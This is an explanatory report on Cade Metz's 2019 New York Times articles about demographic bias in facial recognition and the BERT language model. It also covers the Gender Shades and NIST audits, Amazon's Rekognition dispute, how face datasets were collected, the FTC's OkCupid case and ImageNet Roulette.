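# Cade Metz's 2019 New York Times reporting on bias in facial recognition and language models

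## The articles and the ideas they rest on

Cade Metz is a technology journalist who has covered artificial intelligence for The New York Times since 2017. In 2019 he wrote five news articles, two of them with his colleague Natasha Singer, about how AI systems pick up faults from their training data and how companies and researchers collect that data. Most concern software that works with faces. One concerns BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words in text and released in 2018. The word "bias" is associated with all five articles, but it covers several different complaints, and one article is hardly about bias.

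Before joining the Times, Metz worked at PC Magazine and The Register, then spent six years at Wired, where he was a senior staff writer. When the Times hired him, its business editor told staff in a memo that Metz was already writing a book about the small group of AI researchers who had moved into the largest technology companies (Chris Roush, *NY Times hires Metz to cover emerging tech*). His new beat covered AI, driverless cars, robotics and virtual reality, according to Duke University's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021). The book, *Genius Makers*, came out in March 2021. In 2026 the Times chose Metz to open a dedicated AI beat on its Science desk, according to SV Authors Fest's *Cade Metz*.

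Metz's work on the book overlapped with his work for the newspaper. In 2018 he interviewed Margaret Mitchell, who built Google's Ethical AI team, for the book, and she appears in his April 2019 article as one of the researchers criticising Amazon. An essay Metz adapted from the book in 2021 revisits several of the 2019 cases and explains them more fully than the news articles had room to.

### The 2019 articles

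- 3 April, with Natasha Singer. Metz and Singer (2019), in *A.I. Experts Question Amazon’s Facial-Recognition Technology*, reported that at least 25 AI researchers had signed a letter calling on Amazon to stop selling its face software, Rekognition, to law enforcement.
- 13 July. In The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* (2019), Metz described how companies and universities had built large collections of face photos, often without the knowledge of the people in them, and shared many of them around the world.
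- 20 September. Metz wrote about ImageNet Roulette, a website that attached labels to people's selfies, some of them insulting. The New Daily's *‘Nerd’, ‘non-smoker’, ‘wrongdoer’* (2019) is an Australian reprint of that article.
- 11 November. Metz (2019), in *We Teach A.I. Systems Everything, Including Our Biases*, reported that BERT tended to link words, "programmer" among them, with men. The same article also circulates under the headline *A.I. Systems Echo Biases They’re Fed, Putting Scientists on Guard*.
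- 19 December, again with Singer. The two covered a study of facial recognition software by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, which found that many of the systems made more errors on some groups of people than on others.

Two more of Metz's articles from that year are closely related to these but fall slightly outside the topic. *Is Ethical Artificial Intelligence Even Possible?* (Metz, 1 March 2019) is about the ethics promises that AI companies were making, with Clarifai as the main example. Clarifai is a New York start-up whose software recognises objects in photos and video, and some of its employees were objecting to its military work. Metz briefly notes that face services can be much less accurate on women and on people with darker skin, but the dispute at Clarifai was over weapons. Liz O'Sullivan, an employee who resigned, gave weapons as her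 reason in an essay for the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation. The March article is best read as background to the July one, in which Clarifai and O'Sullivan reappear.

The other related article, *A.I. Is Learning From Humans. Many Humans* (The New York Times, 16 August 2019), describes the office workers who label the examples that AI systems learn from. It covers a part of building these systems that the bias articles mostly leave unexplained, though it isn't about bias either.

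Readers also credit Metz, or could easily credit him, with articles by other people. Singer alone wrote the Times's January 2019 article on the study of Amazon's software, *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*. Eight days after the BERT article, the paper published Smith's *Dealing With Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of interviews with three women who work in AI. The web addresses of those two November pieces differ only in the date.

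### How examples become behaviour

All five articles depend on the technical idea that nobody writes the rules these systems follow. A neural network is a mathematical system that learns patterns by adjusting many numbers to fit a set of examples, such as photos or sentences, called its training data.

A network that sorts photos into categories receives each photo as a long list of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. It multiplies those numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through more layers of similar arithmetic. The last layer produces a score for each category, such as dog, birthday party or beach, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

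At first the weights are random, so the scores are worthless. To improve them, the training program feeds in a correctly labeled photo and measures how far the network's scores are from the label. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower this error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds of this, the network sorts its training photos well, and it usually sorts new photos well too if they resemble the training photos.

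That proviso causes a good deal of the trouble. Training pushes down the average error over all the examples, and an average mostly reflects whoever is most numerous. Suppose that a share *s* of the faces in a collection belong to group A and the rest to group B. Then:

average error = *s* × (error on A) + (1 − *s*) × (error on B)

When *s* is 0.8, cutting group A's error by one percentage point lowers the average error four times as much as cutting group B's by one point. A system that got 1 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B wrong would have an average error of 4.8 percent. Its makers could advertise it as 95 percent accurate, and that would be true on a test set with the same mix of faces. Having few examples of group B also raises the group's error rate, because the network has little from which to learn how its members differ from one another.

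The figure of 0.8 is realistic. In *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?*, the essay adapted from his book, Metz (2021) recounted how Deborah Raji, who was working at Clarifai in 2017, scrolled through the faces the company was using to train its facial recognition software. More than 80 percent of the faces were of white people, and more than 70 percent of those were male, so white men made up at least 56 percent of the collection. Raji expected the software to do a decent job on white people but to fail on people of colour, and probably on women.

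A collection of images can also mislead a network even when it has plenty of examples of everyone. Clarifai was building a filter to remove pornography from social networks, and trained it on thousands of images from pornography sites and thousands of innocuous ones from stock photo services. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography. Skin colour therefore helped to distinguish the two sets, and because training reinforces any feature that helps, the filter was learning to treat images of Black people as pornographic, though nobody at the company had chosen that rule.

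Bias can also enter through the labels that people give to training images. The August article opens with one of these labelers, Namita Pradhan, who sat at a desk in Bhubaneswar, India, and drew digital circles around polyps in a video of a patient's colon. Metz noted that she had no training as a doctor. A network is trained to treat the labeler's marks as correct, and no step in training would reveal that the labeler was mistaken or unkind. Bad labels can lead a system to miss a polyp or to apply an insulting word to a person. ImageNet Roulette labeled Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African-American man, a "wrongdoer" after he uploaded a photo of himself smiling.

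BERT's main training needs no human labelers, because the text supplies the answers. The training program hides a word in a sentence, the network scores candidates for the gap, and the hidden word is the correct answer. Metz gave the example "I want to ____ that car because it is cheap". A company can therefore train on thousands of books and Wikipedia articles without paying anybody to label them. The correct answers also reflect the writers' habits, so if they mostly wrote "he" near "programmer", training rewards a high score for "he".

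James Dobson, a cultural historian at Dartmouth College who has written a book on the beginnings of computer vision, told the Times in 2023 that the issue was "more complicated than data bias", since engineers still build on programs from decades when mostly white men worked in the field and hardly discussed race. Another objection to blaming only the data is that underexposure spoils pictures of dark skin more than pictures of light skin. *Why Racial Bias is Prevalent in Facial Recognition Technology*, from a Harvard law journal, points out that manufacturers historically calibrated cameras for light skin. The camera argument seems stronger, because the cause can be measured and even a perfectly balanced face dataset would not repair a bad photo at the moment of use.

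### The Google Photos error

In the BERT article, Metz gave a 2015 example of what researchers had long warned about: Google's photo app had labelled African-Americans as "gorillas". He covered the incident in one sentence, but the 2021 essay has the full story.

In June 2015 a friend sent Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, a link to some snapshots on the new Google Photos service, which sorted pictures into folders by what they showed. In a folder named "gorillas", Alciné found more than 80 photos he had taken of a friend, who is Black, at a concert in Prospect Park almost a year before. He posted a screenshot on Twitter, and later said he might have overlooked a single wrong tag.

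One wrong tag could be an accident of light or angle, but eighty of the same person suggest that the network could not reliably distinguish that face from the images in its gorilla category. A shortage of similar faces in the training data would produce this error. Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology later said that the company had not trained the system on enough images of Black people, as Zachary Small (2023) reported in *Black Artists Say A.I. Shows Bias, With Algorithms Erasing Their History*. This is the most likely cause, though it rests on the word of two unnamed insiders.

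Google responded by removing the category, which Metz called the easiest fix. A network of this kind produces a score for each category, and the software around it can ignore one of them without anyone changing the weights or gathering new photos. This stops the insulting label, but the network gets no better at recognising Black people, and customers can no longer search for actual gorillas. Google also blocked searches for monkeys. The underlying problem was still there in May 2023, eight years later. Alciné compared the situation to making lasagna, where getting the early ingredients wrong ruins the dish and is very hard to undo.

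### Three complaints under one word

Unlike the others, the July article is about consent and surveillance. It covers who took these people's photos, whether anyone asked them, and which governments and companies now have the files. "Bias" occurs in it only inside the word "unbiased", in a statement from the dating site OkCupid, whose users' photos Clarifai had obtained. The complaint would stand even if the software never made a mistake, and such accuracy would make things worse for someone worried about being followed.

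The April and December articles are about unequal error, in which a system is wrong more often for one group than for another. Showing unequal error requires a correct answer to check against. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, so a researcher can count the mistakes for each group and compare the rates. The Google Photos case technically fits this category, since the label was plainly false. It was so wounding because it echoed a much older racist comparison, which the network had no information about.

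The complaint in the November article is about stereotyped association, in which a system links a group with a role or trait, as when it links "programmer" with "he". Often there is no right answer to check the system against. If the pronoun is blanked out of a sentence about an unnamed programmer, either "he" or "she" could fill the blank, but a researcher can measure how strongly the model favors one over the other. The September article is mostly about this kind of bias too. No photo of a face can show that someone is an orphan or a wrongdoer, so measuring how accurately ImageNet Roulette assigned those labels would miss the point. Trevor Paglen, who made the site with the researcher Kate Crawford, told Metz, in a remark that Smithsonian Magazine also carried, that they wanted to show how bias, racism and misogyny "move from one system to the next".

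It helps to keep the complaints separate because fixing one can make another worse. The obvious way to reduce unequal error is to collect more photos of the people whom the software gets wrong, but that can add to the complaint about where the photos come from. OkCupid said that Clarifai first approached it in 2014 about whether they could build "unbiased A.I. and facial recognition technology". Reducing bias was therefore part of the stated case for a collaboration that Metz reported, five years later, as an example of the problem with how photos are obtained. More data would not obviously correct stereotyped associations, since even a perfectly representative sample of the last century's books would have far more male programmers than female ones.

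The complaints also appear together in a single article. The researchers who wrote to Amazon objected to the software's record on women and on people with darker skin. They also objected that no law kept police from using it in ways that infringe civil liberties, a problem that better accuracy would not solve.

Unequal error rates can occur in two kinds of software that newspapers tend to confuse. Facial recognition checks whether two images show the same person, or searches for a person in a collection of faces. Face analysis estimates a trait such as sex or age from a face, without identifying anyone. Biometric Update, a trade publication, has complained that press reports call both "facial recognition". The April headline used that term, but the study it referred to tested how accurately Amazon's software identified people's sex. The federal study in December tested facial recognition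 itself. A high error rate in identifying sex is a reason to worry about a company's facial recognition software, but it does not show how often that software would mistake a stranger for a suspect.

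## April and December 2019: error rates in face software

### The letter to Amazon

On 3 April 2019 a group of AI researchers published an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Amazon offered the software through its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and had named the police in Orlando, Florida, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, as early customers. *A.I. Experts Question Amazon’s Facial-Recognition Technology* reported at least 25 signatories, and The Star counted 26. The best known was Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, a week earlier for his work on neural networks. Others worked at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The Times did not mention Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, whose signature was arguably more awkward for Amazon than Bengio's.

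The article quotes the letter, blog posts by two Amazon executives, Matt Wood and Michael Punke, and a talk by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Wood complained of tests "inconsistent with how the service is designed to be used". An Amazon spokeswoman told Metz and Singer that the company had updated Rekognition since the study behind the letter and had found no differences in error rates by gender or race in its own similar tests. Amazon also said it had received no reports of police misusing the software. But the company would not disclose how the police used Rekognition or whether it placed any restrictions on them, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no misuse occurred.

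### The two audits

The dispute goes back to a study by Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2016 she was trying to get a program to track her face for a class project. It failed until she put on a white Halloween mask, as Metz recounted in 2021. She then began testing commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photo.

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and populations near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the first three as lighter and the last three as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++,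 a product of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of each group whose sex each service got wrong.

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

An error rate of 35 percent is very poor for a commercial product, since tossing a coin would be wrong half the time. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for more than 60 percent of each service's mistakes.

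Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa separately, because the European parliaments published sharper portraits than some of the African ones, and photo quality could have affected the results. South Africa's portraits were consistent, and its members' skin varied widely. The pattern was the same there. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. The researchers suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

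A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) extended the audit to Amazon in *Actionable Auditing*. In August 2018, they ran the same portraits through updated versions of the three services, as well as those of Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. Amazon's service misclassified the gender of 8.66 percent of the faces. It mistook women for men 19 percent of the time and darker-skinned women for men 31 percent of the time, but it never misclassified a lighter-skinned man.

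All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini studied this as a possible effect of publicly naming the companies. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's software on these portraits before, so the comparison cannot show whether those two had also been improving.

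### Amazon's objection

Wood defended the company in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, arguing mainly that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Guessing someone's sex is face analysis, while police use facial recognition, and he called the two "completely different" in their technology and training data. He also wrote that the researchers had used a version from before a large November 2018 update and had not given their confidence threshold, the score above which a user accepts the software's answer. Amazon told police to set it at 99 percent.

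Wood cited two tests that Amazon had run. In the first, the software classified the sex of 12,000 people from six ethnic groups, with no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In the second, it compared photos of members of parliament with a million other faces and produced no false positives at the 99 percent threshold.

He was right about the distinction. To guess a person's sex, software looks at one photo and picks one of two categories. To recognise someone, a neural network turns each of two photos into a list of numbers, and the software reports a match if the similarity between the lists reaches a threshold.

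The letter's signatories argued that the two were nonetheless closely related, and that developers could use the same face datasets to train both. VentureBeat quoted their conclusion that bias in one was therefore "cause for concern in the other". This claim is modest and reasonable, since a shortage of photos of dark-skinned women could make software worse at both tasks.

They also responded on the threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the Washington County sheriff's office had admitted that it did not follow Amazon's recommendation. A test with no false matches at 99 percent is little evidence of how the software performs for an office that uses a different setting. The signatories also objected to Amazon's ethnic categories, because people in one ethnic group can have very different skin colours. Wood reported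 no figure for missed matches, which a high threshold tends to increase.

Some evidence about matching itself already existed. *Amazon's Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* (Singer, 2018) reported that in July 2018 the ACLU had used Rekognition to compare photos of federal lawmakers with photos of people charged with crimes, and got 28 false matches. Amazon disputed that test as well. The test was small, but Wood's main objection does not apply to it.

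Wood's complaint about the outdated version is harder to settle. If he was right, the audit tested Rekognition as it was before November 2018. But the evidence that the newer version did better came from Amazon's own test, which used different photos and grouped people by ethnicity instead of skin type.

### What the federal study measured

The December article covered a study that tested facial recognition directly and on a far larger scale. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, all from US government files: police mugshots, visa photos, immigration benefit application photos and border-crossing photos. They agreed with Amazon that the two MIT audits had not tested recognition, although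 people widely cited the audits as if they had.

The study counted false negatives, where the software fails to match two photos of the same person, and false positives, where it matches photos of two different people. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration photos, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

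A ratio of 100 sounds alarming, but what it means depends on the rate that it multiplies:

wrong matches = comparisons between different people × false positive rate

Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that the software wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people from group A. A million such comparisons produce 10 wrong matches. If group B's rate is 10 times higher, a million comparisons within group B produce 100 wrong matches, and if it is 100 times higher, they produce 1,000. Even then, the software would be right about 99.9 percent of the group B pairs, so a single accuracy figure would barely show the difference. But if a much better algorithm had a rate of 1 in 100 million for group A and the same ratio of 100, it would make only one wrong match per million comparisons in group B.

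Those invented numbers also illustrate a problem with using one threshold for everyone. The operator could raise it until group B's rate was acceptable, but the software would then miss more matches in both groups.

Police often search a whole collection of photos instead of comparing two, and the results for these searches were more mixed. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) quoted the agency's summary, which reported more false positives for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. But Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for several developers' search algorithms. One of these, from the Japanese company NEC, was on many measures the most accurate they had tested. The technology can therefore work without large differences between groups.

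The ratios matter less in another kind of police search. Investigators can set the threshold to zero, so that the software always returns, say, the 50 most similar faces. Every search for someone who isn't in the collection then produces false candidates, whatever that person's race. The outcome depends on the person who reviews the candidates. Grother and colleagues did not test that step, but they cited evidence that people vary widely in this skill and that some are poor at it.

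They also did not investigate causes, though their results contain some clues. Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. False positive rates were unequal even in high-quality photos, so bad cameras cannot fully explain the differences. Photo quality seems to matter more for false negatives. Black people had the lowest false negative rate in the carefully lit mugshots, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in the poorer border photos.

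Amazon's software was not among the 189 algorithms tested. Wood had written in January that Rekognition ran on too large a system for anyone to download and test outside AWS. The study supports the researchers' general argument, because it found unequal error in most of the algorithms it tested, but it did not measure the problem in the product they wanted Amazon to stop selling. Craig Watson, a manager at NIST, warned against generalising "across all the technology", while Buolamwini called the study a "comprehensive rebuttal" to claims that bias was not an issue or had been overcome, as Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics* reported. The two statements are compatible, and both concern algorithms from 2019, so the study's ratios are not a guide to the software that police forces use in 2026.

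### Amazon's halt and what followed

Fourteen months after the letter, Amazon gave the signatories much of what they wanted. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, it announced a one-year halt to police use of its facial recognition. IBM had left the business days earlier. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules, Fortune (2020) reported. In May 2021 it extended the halt "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The Associated Press noted that the company did not say why.

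In 2024 Amazon still said it was keeping the promise. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* described a British lawsuit in which a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged that the company had broken it by selling Rekognition services to UK law enforcement. Amazon answered that it did not let police use the face comparison feature. Face comparison is the feature that can lead to a false arrest, but Raji and Buolamwini had audited a different one.

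Rekognition remains on sale. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* announced that two features, for streaming video and for analysing images in bulk, would close to new customers on 30 April 2026, and that the others would continue. The halt also covers only police, not armies. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* reports that leaked documents indicate an Israeli military department uploaded the photos in early 2024 for analysis. AWS replied that it could not see its customers' workloads. If so, it is unclear how the company could check whether a customer follows the 99 percent rule, or how reliable its assurance about misuse in 2019 was.

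Congress has not passed the rules that Amazon said it was waiting for. On 25 September 2026, five Democratic lawmakers reintroduced a bill that would bar federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without explicit permission from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). It would also withhold some federal grants from states that did not pass similar bans. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, linked the bill to two lawsuits the ACLU filed in 2026, in Maryland and Florida, over arrests that followed false matches.

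### Fault and remedy in the two articles

The April article's opening sentence says that the researchers wanted Amazon to stop selling to the police because the software was biased against women and people of colour. The corresponding sentence in the letter gives a different reason: "as legislation and safeguards to prevent misuse are not in place". Metz and Singer quoted the first half of that sentence but not the reason, although they quoted the letter's point about missing laws just before it. If the reason is bias, a more accurate product answers the complaint, but if it is the lack of law, Amazon should stop selling until legislators act. The article holds up Microsoft as the company that listened to its critics and improved, but it also reports Microsoft's support for a Washington State bill, which later passed, requiring public notices and, for searches for specific people, court orders.

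In December the criticism extended beyond one company. The headline called many facial recognition systems biased, but Grother and colleagues wrote of "demographic differentials" and accused nobody. They placed the first responsibility on operators, who should find out how their particular algorithm performs on the photos it will handle. They suggested that developers research more diverse training data and higher thresholds. They did not say how large a difference between groups is too large, and noted that nobody had formally set such a limit for any use of biometrics.

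## July and September 2019: how face photos and labels were collected

Grother and colleagues suggested that developers look into more diverse training data, which would require more face photos. Metz's July article, published five months before their study, had reported that companies and universities were getting such photos from sources including social networks, photo websites, a dating service, and cameras in restaurants and on college campuses. Nobody had a precise count of the resulting datasets, and no authority oversaw them.

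### Four face datasets

In 2014, Stanford researchers tapped into a camera at Brainwash, a San Francisco café, and collected more than 10,000 images over three days. They named the dataset after the café. Their 2015 paper did not address whether the customers knew they were being photographed. The researchers then shared the images, and according to The New York Times, academics associated with China's National University of Defense Technology and with Megvii used them. Megvii makes Face++, one of the services that Buolamwini and Gebru audited. The newspaper had previously reported that Megvii provided technology for monitoring Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. A Stanford official said the university does not track how research materials are used after it makes them public.

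Duke University's dataset, Duke MTMC, also dates from 2014. Eight cameras on campus recorded more than two million video frames showing over 2,700 people. Carlo Tomasi, a computer scientist who helped create it, said that signs marked the cameras and gave a phone number or email address for anyone who wanted to opt out. The café's customers are not known to have had as much notice.

Tomasi also objected to the article's premise. He said that his group did not do face recognition, and that the angles and lighting made the footage a poor source of faces. The group wanted to analyse complex motion, he said, and its subjects "could have been bicycles, cars, ants, fish, amoebas or elephants". He is probably right about the faces, but MTMC stands for multi-target, multi-camera, and the task was to follow the same people from one camera to the next. Software that does this well can track someone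 across a campus without a clear view of their face, so his answer doesn't resolve the worry about surveillance.

Microsoft's MS Celeb was much larger, with over 10 million images of more than 100,000 people, or roughly 100 images each. Having many photos of each person matters because a facial recognition network has to learn during training to give similar lists of numbers to different photos of the same person, and dissimilar lists to photos of different people. It can't learn to match photos of the same person if it has only one photo of each.

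The name MS Celeb suggested that the people in it were celebrities, whose photos many researchers considered acceptable to use. It also included academics and privacy activists, among them Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and the cybersecurity journalist Kim Zetter. Zetter had not known she was in it. "We're all just fodder for the development of these surveillance systems," she told the newspaper. She called the idea of sharing the images with foreign governments and militaries "egregious".

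Much of this part of the article draws on the work of Adam Harvey, an activist in Germany who tracked the use of such datasets on a website called MegaPixels. Metz cited Harvey's documentation but did not quote him. Microsoft's dataset was taken offline in the spring of 2019 and Brainwash in June, after Harvey drew attention to them. Removing a dataset from its original website does not remove existing copies, and researchers and activists told Metz that people were most likely still using them.

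Harvey's method also affected which datasets came to light, because he traced them through published papers and other researchers' citations of those papers. Facebook and Google had most likely built the largest collections but did not distribute them, so outsiders had much less information about them.

The fourth case was different because a company collected the photos, which came from dating profiles. Matt Zeiler, the founder and chief executive of Clarifai, told Metz that his company had built a face dataset with images from OkCupid, which it could access because some of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. Clarifai used the images to build a service that guessed the age, sex and race of a face. By this report's definitions that is face analysis, although later accounts of the case mostly use the term facial recognition.

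Zeiler was unapologetic about having a deal to train face recognition models on images from a large social network. He would not name the network but said the network's terms of service allowed this. Clarifai would sell facial recognition to foreign governments, militaries and police departments in the right circumstances. He said people needed to have "some level of trust" in companies like his. Clarifai had also started work on a tool to collect images from Insecam, a website that taps into surveillance cameras without authorisation. Zeiler said the company dropped the project in 2018, after some employees protested and before it had gathered any images.

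Liz O'Sullivan, who had overseen one of Clarifai's face datasets, took the opposing view, telling Metz that the work had shown her "these companies are not respectful of privacy". Metz wrote that she left in January 2019 to protest such practices, but in her own essay about resigning, she gave weapons as the reason. She could have had both motives, but the essay is better evidence of why she left. By July she was helping to build a tool that would let people check whether their photos were in the openly shared datasets.

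### The OkCupid case

Zeiler's admission led to a federal investigation. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, set out its allegations in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*. No court has tested them.

In September 2014 Zeiler emailed Maxwell Krohn, one of OkCupid's founders, to ask for photos. He wrote that Clarifai was collecting data and had just realised that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million user photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and chief technology officer were directly involved. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid did not limit how Clarifai could use the data.

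OkCupid and Clarifai had no business relationship, but according to the FTC, all of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. Zeiler mentioned only "some" of them. One founder was still OkCupid's president. Another had become chief executive of Match Group, LLC, part of the dating company that bought OkCupid in 2011 and also owns Tinder.

OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and companies in the same corporate family, or when the law required it. For anyone else, it promised to inform users and let them opt out. The FTC accused OkCupid of deception, alleging that Clarifai fitted none of these categories and that OkCupid never told its users. If the policy had said that OkCupid might give photos to any AI company it liked, this charge would have failed, even though Clarifai would have received the same photos.

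The FTC also accused OkCupid and Match of years of concealment. Its main example is the statement they gave to the Times in July 2019, when an OkCupid spokeswoman said the site "did not enter into any commercial agreement then". On the FTC's account, this was literally true because OkCupid had given the photos away without a contract or payment, but readers would hardly have guessed from it that OkCupid's own executives had arranged the transfer. The FTC alleged that executives at both companies had prepared the statement and that it obscured what had happened. Metz reported that the spokeswoman had not addressed whether Clarifai got the photos without OkCupid's consent. OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion that it had released their information to Clarifai was false.

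The investigation took more than six years. In March 2020 the FTC demanded documents from Match, and in May 2022 it asked a federal court in Washington to enforce the demand. Bloomberg Law's *Match Faces Probe Over Dating Photos’ Alleged Use in Database* (2022) traced the matter to the Times article. Match asked to seal the proceedings and to obtain evidence about the agency's motives, but a magistrate judge refused both requests, according to *Match Group’s Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* (Mealey's, 2023). In June 2025 the court granted the FTC's petition in part.

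A private lawsuit against Clarifai had failed by then. The plaintiff sued in Illinois, where state law requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans. In 2021 the court found that it had no jurisdiction. Clarifai had sold to only two customers in the state, for a total of seven cents, according to Privacy World's *Following court win on BIPA claims, FTC ramps up investigation* (2022). The court never ruled on whether Clarifai had needed the users' consent.

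On 30 March 2026 the FTC filed its complaint in a Texas federal court with a settlement that Match and OkCupid had already signed. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), the companies neither admit nor deny the allegations, and they pay nothing. Reuters explained that the FTC has no authority to impose penalties for such violations.

The order bars the companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share, protect or delete personal information, why they do so, or how their privacy controls work. It does not bar them from sharing photos or require them to notify the people whose photos went to Clarifai. It covers only OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, so it excludes Match's other sites, including Tinder. The order expires after 20 years, although the FTC described the ban as permanent.

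The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* cited lawyers at the law firm Venable who noted that the order imposes no continuing compliance programme. However, each company must file a sworn compliance report after one year and keep records of privacy complaints for ten years, and the FTC can demand further documents with two weeks' notice.

Such an order has the force of law only once a judge signs it, as the FTC noted when it announced the settlement. The judge had not signed this one by early May 2026, more than a month after the filing.

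Clarifai was not a defendant in the FTC's case, and the agency did not accuse it of wrongdoing, but on 7 April 2026 the company certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman called the issue baseless and said Democrats had manufactured it.

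Deleting the models matters as much as deleting the photos, because a trained network keeps working after the photos are gone. Each photo slightly changes many of the network's weights, so an engineer can't simply remove one person's contribution. The most reliable remedy is to discard the network or retrain it from the start without those photos. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. The deletion came more than eleven years after the transfer, and the only public evidence for it is the company's own statement.

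### Would the photos have made the software fairer?

OkCupid's claim that the 2014 contact was about building "unbiased" software deserves some suspicion. The claim comes from the same statement that the FTC says obscured the facts, and the line Reuters quoted from Zeiler's email is about the quantity of data.

It is also unclear whether the OkCupid photos were among the training faces that Deborah Raji scrolled through at Clarifai in 2017. More than 80 percent of those faces were of white people, so the OkCupid photos had not balanced the collection if they were in it. If they were not, Clarifai was training its facial recognition software on a lopsided set even though it had a large stock of other faces.

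Collecting more photos would not have fixed this unless the mix of people also changed. Suppose a company has a million face photos, 800,000 of them of white people. Adding three million more with the same mix leaves the white share at 80 percent. To reach an even split between white people and everyone else, the company would have to add 600,000 photos, all of people who are not white. To select those photos, it would have to know or guess each person's race. Reducing bias by adding photos therefore tends to require more faces and more sensitive information about people, which makes consent more important.

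The company could instead discard 600,000 photos of white people. Each group would then have 200,000 photos, and the company wouldn't need to collect more, but the network would have much less to learn from. The software might become fairer partly by getting worse at recognising white people, and few companies would want to sell such software.

### ImageNet Roulette

The September article focused on the labels attached to photos in ImageNet. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began assembling this collection of more than 14 million images in the late 2000s to teach software to recognise objects. Like Clarifai's OkCupid dataset, it used photos that people had put online for other reasons.

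The labels came from WordNet, a database of English that Princeton researchers started in the 1980s. WordNet groups words that mean the same thing and files each group under a broader one, so strawberry falls under berry, and berry under fruit. The ImageNet team used these groups as its categories. For each one, it searched the web for images, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm which images matched the definition.

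This works well for strawberries, because anyone can check whether a picture contains one. But WordNet also has a branch for kinds of person, and since WordNet is meant to cover the language, that branch includes insults, slurs and words for things that don't show in a photo. A worker shown a stranger's face and the definition of "orphan" or "wrongdoer" could judge only by appearance, but the procedure recorded the answer as the same kind of fact as whether a picture contains a strawberry.

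Kate Crawford, a researcher who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen made ImageNet Roulette to show people ImageNet's person categories. They trained a neural network only on those with at least 100 images. When someone uploaded a photo, the site looked for a face, ran the network on it and displayed the top-scoring category, even if it was a poor fit.

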